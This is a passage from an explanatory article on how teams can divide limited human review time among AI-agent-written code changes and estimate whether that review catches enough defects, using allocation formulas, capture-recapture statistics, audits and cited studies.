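λpL·e^(−λt) dollars per hour

Setting this equal for both kinds of change gives a fixed gap between their review times, because a novel change has three times as many expected defects:

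time on a novel change − time on a familiar change = ln(3) / 0.8 = 1.37 hours

The total must be 8 hours, so each familiar change gets about 5 minutes and each novel one gets 87 minutes. The next table compares this with other ways to divide the time.

| Plan | Each familiar change | Each novel change | Expected loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reading | 0 | 0 | $5,000 |
| Ideal time on familiar changes, the rest on novel ones | 35 minutes | 26 minutes | $3,385 |
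| Equal time on every change | 32 minutes | 32 minutes | $3,263 |
| All the time on novel changes | 0 | 1.6 hours | $2,834 |
| Equal value of the last minute | 5 minutes | 1.45 hours | $2,824 |
| Ideal time on everything (15.7 hours) | 35 minutes | 1.96 hours | $1,875 |

The best plan for 8 hours of review beats splitting the time equally by $439, but it beats skipping the familiar changes by only $10. Five minutes is barely enough to open a change and find out what it is for, so in practice the reviewer may as well leave the familiar changes to automated checks. With less than 6.9 hours, the formula allocates no time to the familiar changes.

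A reviewer who clears the easy changes first does worse than one who spends the same time on every change, because most of the expected defects are in the changes left until last. Starting with the easy changes is natural, since it shortens the queue quickly.

When the best plan's 8 hours run out, another hour of reading would save about $151 and cost $100, so the team should try to add review hours. The case for adding them is stronger if agents' output doubles to twenty familiar changes and ten novel ones. With the same 8 hours, the best plan would then leave $7,164 of expected loss, about two and a half times as much as before.

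All these figures hold only if the team can tell which changes are novel. Nobody would read a change that looks familiar but isn't, which is a strong reason to read a few of the familiar-looking changes at random.

### Who pays for a change that is hard to review

Someone using a coding agent can produce a change in minutes and leave a reviewer they don't know to work out whether it is correct. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls the missing explanation, testing and ownership "reviewability debt" because the reviewer has to supply what the submitter left out. In its survey of 239 practitioners, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

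Most reviewers surveyed now set conditions before they start a review. Two-thirds want the tests to pass first, and 41.8% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. When asked what makes them postpone or skip an AI-written change, 64.9% chose a vague or generic description, 51.0% chose a very large change that nobody had broken into smaller parts, and 46.4% chose unfamiliar code without context or a reason for the change.

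Postponing review of unfamiliar code is sensible if the submitter then supplies context that helps the reviewer find defects faster. Some respondents proposed asking for evidence suited to the change. For example, a database change could come with an estimate of how the query will run, the size of the table used to test it and a way to undo the change. Preparing this evidence could take the submitter ten minutes and save the reviewer an hour.

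If a queue simply moves unfamiliar changes to the back, reviewers spend their hours on changes that were probably right anyway and reach the risky ones when they are tired or a deadline is close. A team needs a rule that moves those changes back to the front once the missing information arrives.

Meta removes low-risk changes from its human review queue. Its RADAR system originally let through the safest 25% of certain changes, and Meta later raised that to 50%. For changes written by people, RADAR can also let the author merge before a colleague reviews the code. Reviewing after the merge keeps the queue from delaying a release, but reviewers spend just as long reading, and users may encounter a defect before the reviewer finds it.

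### More code, but not many more releases

If review and other human work hold back software production, much faster coding should lead to only slightly faster delivery. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this with records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when AI tools were less common.

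Adopting autocomplete, then agents that work alongside the developer, and then agents that work alone raised the number of commits (saved sets of edits) by 180% in total, the number of projects by 50%, and the number of releases by 30%. The 30% covers only autocomplete and agents that work alongside the developer, because the researchers have no estimate of how agents that work alone affect releases.

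The gains shrank at almost every stage. For agents that work alongside the developer, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. AI often writes longer code than people do, which inflates the line count but can't explain the gap between pull requests and releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Their best fit has an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. For a single stage, a standard version of the model with their fitted values is:

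output = (0.75·x^(−3) + 0.25·h^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here x is the input from the previous stage and h is human effort, both relative to their starting levels. If human effort stays the same, doubling x raises output by 43%, and multiplying x by ten raises output by 59%. Further increases add almost nothing. Only more human effort, or AI that can do some of the human work, would raise the limit.

The fit uses only the autocomplete data, and the researchers call their model highly stylised. The fit also doesn't show that review is the cause. Testing, design, and deciding what to build could hold back releases just as much. Developers may also be delivering more changes in each release.

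Figures from app stores suggest another limit, which more review would not remove. The number of new apps rose in several large marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces examined. Some of the code waiting for review may not be worth reviewing. A team can ask whether it wants a change before deciding how closely to check it.

### Whether people should keep reading code

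When there isn't time to read every change, some practitioners want to keep people reading code, and others want them to write specifications and audit samples. The best argument for reading is that it keeps people able to review. Reviewers at Microsoft made more useful comments on files they had reviewed before, so reading a routine change today probably makes it easier to review a difficult one next year. The formula leaves out this effect because it treats λ as fixed. If everyone stops reading a module, it eventually becomes unfamiliar to the whole team, and the reviewer's λ will have fallen by the time an agent submits a risky change there. Contributors to the discussions in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* worry about this loss of understanding, but nobody has measured how quickly it happens.

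AI reviewers still miss too much to work alone on important code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* concludes that its results support merging without human review only for narrow changes with minor consequences.

The case for specifications and audits starts with reviewers running out of time. At the company with the output target, human reviewers approved half of all pull requests without comment. Some of them may have read every line, but requiring a person to approve every change doesn't give reviewers more time to read. It may only produce more approvals and make the code look better checked than it is.

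Adding an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily free those hours either, because people still have to read less to save time. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to report more minor problems, but did not save them time or help them find more serious ones.

Demirer also recommends making teams smaller and moving more people to merging, releasing and maintaining software, where work builds up (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). These recommendations can conflict, because a smaller team has fewer people who know each part of the code.

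Specifications work best for familiar tasks, where people know what can go wrong and existing tests cover much of it. For these tasks, reading a specification and auditing a sample of changes seems a better use of reviewers' limited time than approving every diff. For a novel task, the specification may omit the case that breaks the code, so someone who knows the system should still read the change. No study found so far has compared how many defects each approach catches in novel code. If specifications did well in such a comparison, the case for reading novel changes would be considerably weaker. Until then, a team should also have people read some routine changes in its most important modules to keep their knowledge current.

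### When hours are the limit, and when understanding is

More hours help only if the reviewer can use them to find defects. In the 8-hour example, the reviewer knew the code well enough to find 55% of the defects in an hour, even in novel changes. That team is short of hours, so scalable oversight for it means reducing how much reading each change needs.

If the same reviewer finds only 18% of the defects in an hour on the novel changes (a λ of 0.2), the best plan changes to 30 minutes for each familiar change and 35 for each novel one, because reviewing the novel ones now achieves so little. The remaining expected loss is about $4,000. Doubling the review time to 16 hours reduces it to about $3,230, which is still more than the $2,824 that remains when someone who knows the code reviews for 8 hours. This team doesn't understand the code well enough, so it needs a specialist or a simpler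 design more than extra hours.

AI reviewers can have the same problem. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, they opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs and reported some problem in it in 80.2%, but identified the actual bug in only 56.2%. More effort helps. One model's detection rate rose from about 36% at its lowest effort setting to 57% at its highest, at 23 times the cost.

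AI-written pull requests at the company took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, though they went through no more rounds of revision. The reviewers were clearly short of time and may have been busy with other changes, but they may also have needed longer to work out what the code did.

The limit can also change from task to task. For routine changes, the company's experience supports Bodkin and colleagues' view that volume is the more immediate problem. But a single vehicle protocol in a private language is too difficult for a reviewer who doesn't know the vehicles, even if they have nothing else to review that week.

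To find out whether its reviewers lack time or expertise, a team can take a few novel changes that a reviewer has already approved. That reviewer and someone who knows the module then separately spend an hour looking for defects in each change. If the original reviewer finds more defects, the team needs more review hours. If only the specialist does, hiring more generalists won't help much.

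## Checking whether the review effort is enough

Any plan for dividing review hours depends on how many defects the changes contain and what share of them reviewers find. Most teams can only guess at both numbers. A team can estimate them from its own code by tracing defects that reviewers missed back to the changes that caused them, planting known defects, having two people review the same change separately, or auditing a random sample of lightly reviewed changes. Each method can make reviews look better than they are, and the error is probably larger for novel work.

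To get separate estimates for familiar and novel work, someone has to label each change when it merges. A useful record includes which model wrote the code, who reviewed it, how long the review took, and whether the task was new to the agent, the codebase or the reviewer. If people add the labels months later, they will tend to call a change novel because it went wrong.

### Tracing escaped defects

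Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects*, describe the usual way to measure a review's detection rate:

detection rate = defects found in review / (defects found in review + later defects that review should have caught)

In a project at the insurer Aetna, inspections had found 38 of the 46 defects known after six months of use, or 82%. That percentage can only fall as users report more defects, so a novel feature that few people use may keep a high percentage for a long time.

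The team also has to find out which change caused each late defect. The SZZ method, published in 2005, takes the lines that a fix deleted and looks up the changes that last touched them. It finds nothing when the fix only adds lines, as in the holiday program that accepted negative numbers, where the fix is a new check.

Agents trace defects much better than the 2005 method does. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, Risse and Böhme (2026) report that on Linux kernel bugs their agent had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the 2005 method. In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) let Claude Code choose how to search 79 Java cases. It usually read the history of commit messages before any code. It scored 0.771, or 0.938 after the researchers corrected faults in the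 answer key.

Whether agents look better or worse than people may depend on the tracing method. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used an automatic algorithm and found agents' changes slightly less likely than people's to introduce bugs. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later fixes to the same files, then used human annotators and an AI judge to decide whether each fix repaired something the earlier change had introduced. Within 30 days, 22.9% of agents' merged changes had a possible fix, but only 4.5% had a confirmed one. The odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's in the same repositories. The two studies cover different projects, so the method may not explain the whole disagreement. Still, a later fix to the same file is weak evidence by itself that the earlier change introduced a bug.

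Half of the fixes in that 30-day window came in the first week, so a team gets some information quickly. Other faults take much longer to surface. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes an undefined variable that took 42 days to fix. Of the AI-introduced issues tracked in that study, which include untidy code as well as bugs, 22.7% were still there when the researchers checked.

Late defects can also increase because people search harder for them. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and found that maintainers confirmed a growing share of the reports that involved AI. A team that starts using an AI bug-finder should therefore expect to find more late defects even if its reviews haven't changed. Comparing familiar and novel changes of the same age, searched with the same tools, avoids most of this problem.

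### Planting known defects

In 1972, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting defects in code, originally to evaluate testing. If reviewers find 8 of 10 planted defects, they have presumably found about 80% of the real ones too. If they also found 12 real defects, the estimated total is 12 / 0.8 = 15, which leaves 3 unseen.

This works only if planted and real defects are equally hard to find. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) cites a textbook in which Musa and others argue that planted defects are much easier to find. If the reviewers actually found 60% of the real defects, there were 20 and 8 remain.

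Realistic defects are harder to plant in unfamiliar code, because whoever plants them needs to know how that part of the system fails. Someone who doesn't will plant generic mistakes that any programmer would notice. Reusing defects that escaped earlier reviews is better, provided the reviewer hasn't seen them. Planting also makes defects more common than in daily work, which may make reviewers more alert. The exercise should use a copy of the code that cannot be merged.

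Small trials can look far more conclusive than they are. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, gives a perfect score on 12 cases a 95% lower bound of only 75%. Scoring also needs care, because a reviewer who misses the planted defect but finds a worse real one has not done a bad review. Pereira and colleagues point out that a change may contain defects besides the labelled one, so they count other useful comments separately.

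### Two independent reviews

Capture-recapture, the biologists' method for estimating animal populations, also works on defects if two people review a change without talking to each other.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defects, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's defects. If that reviewer also found half of all the defects, the total is:

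12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, so about 4 remain unseen. The formula divides by zero when the lists have no defects in common. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. It gives an estimated total of 19.4 defects here and works even when the lists don't overlap.

The estimate is too low when some defects are hard for everyone. If the code also held 10 defects that neither reviewer could recognise, the lists would be exactly the same and the estimate would still be 20, but 14 defects would remain instead of 4. Less extreme differences matter as well. For two equally good reviewers, the estimate comes out at roughly:

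true number / (1 + CV²)

Here CV is the standard deviation of the defects' chances of detection, divided by the average chance. Suppose each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of 10 easy defects and a 10% chance of finding each of 10 hard ones. CV² is 0.64, so the estimate is about 12 defects, although there are 20. The two reviewers' lists would mostly overlap, which looks reassuring, but both reviewers would have missed about 8 defects.

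El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated this problem with 30 defects, running 1,000 inspections for each of 48 combinations of defects and reviewers. The table shows Chapman's version for two equally skilled reviewers, each with a 45% chance of noticing an easy defect and a 5% chance of noticing a hard one. The team should inspect again if the pair has found less than 57% of the defects.

| Hard defects among the 30 | Median estimate of the total | Right decisions using the estimate | Right decisions if the team never inspects again |
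|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 82% | 91% |
| 10 | 20 | 22% | 12% |
| 20 | 13 | 20% | 0% |
| 30 | 4 or 5 | 19% | 0% |

Novelty is likely to move a team down this table. When nobody on the team knows that a nightly job depends on a certain file, both reviewers will miss the same defect. No study found so far has tested this, but the arithmetic shows that shared misses make the estimated total too small. This is a strong reason to distrust a low estimate for novel code, while a high estimate is more informative.

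A specialist can remove much of the bias. If one of the two reviewers is equally likely to find every defect, the formula gives the right total on average, even if the other reviewer can't recognise the hard ones. Pairing a generalist with someone who knows the module therefore gives a better estimate than pairing two generalists.

Adding AI reviewers is cheap but does not solve the problem, because they miss many of the same faults. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), one AI reading caught 10.7% of faulty programs that had passed the visible tests, and eight readings together caught 30.0%. Eight independent readings with the same individual catch rate would have caught about 60%. Twenty readings pooled across three model families still missed more than half of the faulty programs, and they flagged 36.0% of correct ones.

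Tests with human inspectors give similar results. Briand and colleagues' capture-recapture evaluation used requirements documents that NASA professionals had inspected. The estimates were generally too low, and the researchers advised against using the method with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best models had a median error of 5% to 16%. A follow-up, *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998), found that the simple formula gave no estimate for 29% of pairs and that some alternatives occasionally produced extreme overestimates.

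El-Emam and Laitenberger were more favourable to using two inspectors, because a team only needs to know whether to inspect again, and an estimate that is 20% too low can still lead to the right decision. But they found that Chapman's version was often right less than 70% of the time. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, also judged the estimates useful for that decision, although theirs were too low after one inspection and too high after two.

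Using past experience to correct the estimate has had mixed results. Runeson and Wohlin (1998), in *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections*, found that it helped. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) adjusted for the errors seen in earlier inspections and found limits to the approach in both theory and data. For novel work, there is also little past experience to use.

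### Auditing lightly reviewed changes

In an audit, the team randomly samples changes that were merged unread or with an approval but no comments, and has someone else review each one carefully. Unlike tracing, an audit can find defects that users haven't run into. The original reviewer shouldn't know in advance which changes the team will audit.

If 60 audits find no defects, the defect rate could still be about 5%. The highest rate that fits the result at 95% confidence is the r that solves:

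(1 − r)^60 = 0.05

This gives 4.9%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 clean audits.

Splitting the sample by familiarity weakens the result further. If 50 of the 60 changes were familiar and 10 were novel, the upper limit is 5.8% for the familiar ones and 26% for the novel ones. A team that wants a useful limit for novel changes has to sample them at a much higher rate than familiar ones.

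These limits also assume that the auditor notices every faulty change. If the auditor catches only 55% of them, the limit for 60 clean audits rises from 4.9% to 8.9%. If ten changes were all faulty, an auditor who doesn't know the code and catches 18% of faulty changes would still pass all ten about 14% of the time. Auditing novel changes is therefore a good use of a specialist's limited time, because a clean report from a non-specialist is weak evidence that the changes are correct.

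### Why merge and revert rates say little

A merge rate counts the reviewers' own decisions, so it rises when reviewers become less careful as well as when the code improves. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) scanned 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and concluded that merging did not reliably indicate quality. Rejections are also hard to interpret. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which the agent had clearly failed in only 35.7% of its rejected changes.

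Reverts are too rare to tell a small team much about whether its review is enough. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits. At that rate, a team merging 100 changes a month would see about one revert. If the rate doubled, the team would still see one or none in roughly a third of months. Developers also fix many defects with a new change instead of a revert, which is one reason the flat revert rate at the company with the output target did not show whether quality had held up.

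### Warning signs and what to do

Most teams already keep records that can show where to look before an audit is finished. Each sign in the table has an innocent explanation worth ruling out first.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Response if the sign is real |
|---|---|---|
| A growing share of approvals have no comment | The changes have become simpler or better | Audit a sample of those approvals. If it finds defects, send each reviewer fewer changes |
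| Review time stays flat as changes grow | The extra lines are renames or generated files | Ask for smaller changes, and hold large ones until a reviewer has time |
| Late defects cluster in unfamiliar components | Someone searched those components harder | Use a reviewer who knows the component, or have a specialist brief the usual one and add tests |
| An agent's change took far more commits than usual | The agent saves its work in small steps | Have a second person read it before it merges |

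The last sign is the number of commits in a change. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that an agent's change with ten times as many commits as another in the same repository had 6.1 times the odds of needing a confirmed fix.

A team should compare late defects with the number of changes to judge whether the defects cluster. If unfamiliar components receive 10% of changes and produce 40% of late defects, a change there is six times as likely to produce a late defect as a change elsewhere.

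### When the agent's model changes

A new model can make all these estimates outdated, because a task that was novel to the old model may be fairly familiar to the new one. The new model may also make mistakes that the team's reviewers have not learned to expect.

Models can change faster than a team can collect evidence. He et al. list three major model releases during their study, in September and November 2025 and February 2026. A team that audits five changes a week needs twelve weeks to audit 60, and may be using another model by then. The company's usage records did not show which model each developer had used, so the researchers could not tell when anyone switched.

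No study has tested how often to re-estimate, but it seems sensible to do so whenever the team changes models and about every three months otherwise, since the codebase and the reviewers change too. On the day it switches models, the team can run the new model on a fixed set of the team's past tasks, some familiar and some novel, with tests that the agent can't see. If the AI reviewer's model has changed as well, the team should also repeat the planted-defect test on it, which takes little work.

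If a new model does well on past tasks of some kind, the team can move that kind of task towards the familiar category, but it shouldn't drop human review at once. In the earlier example, a team needed 43 one-hour reviews in a row that found nothing before it could stop reading such changes. That count should start again with the new model. Until the team reaches 43 again, tasks that were novel to the old model should keep their old level of review.
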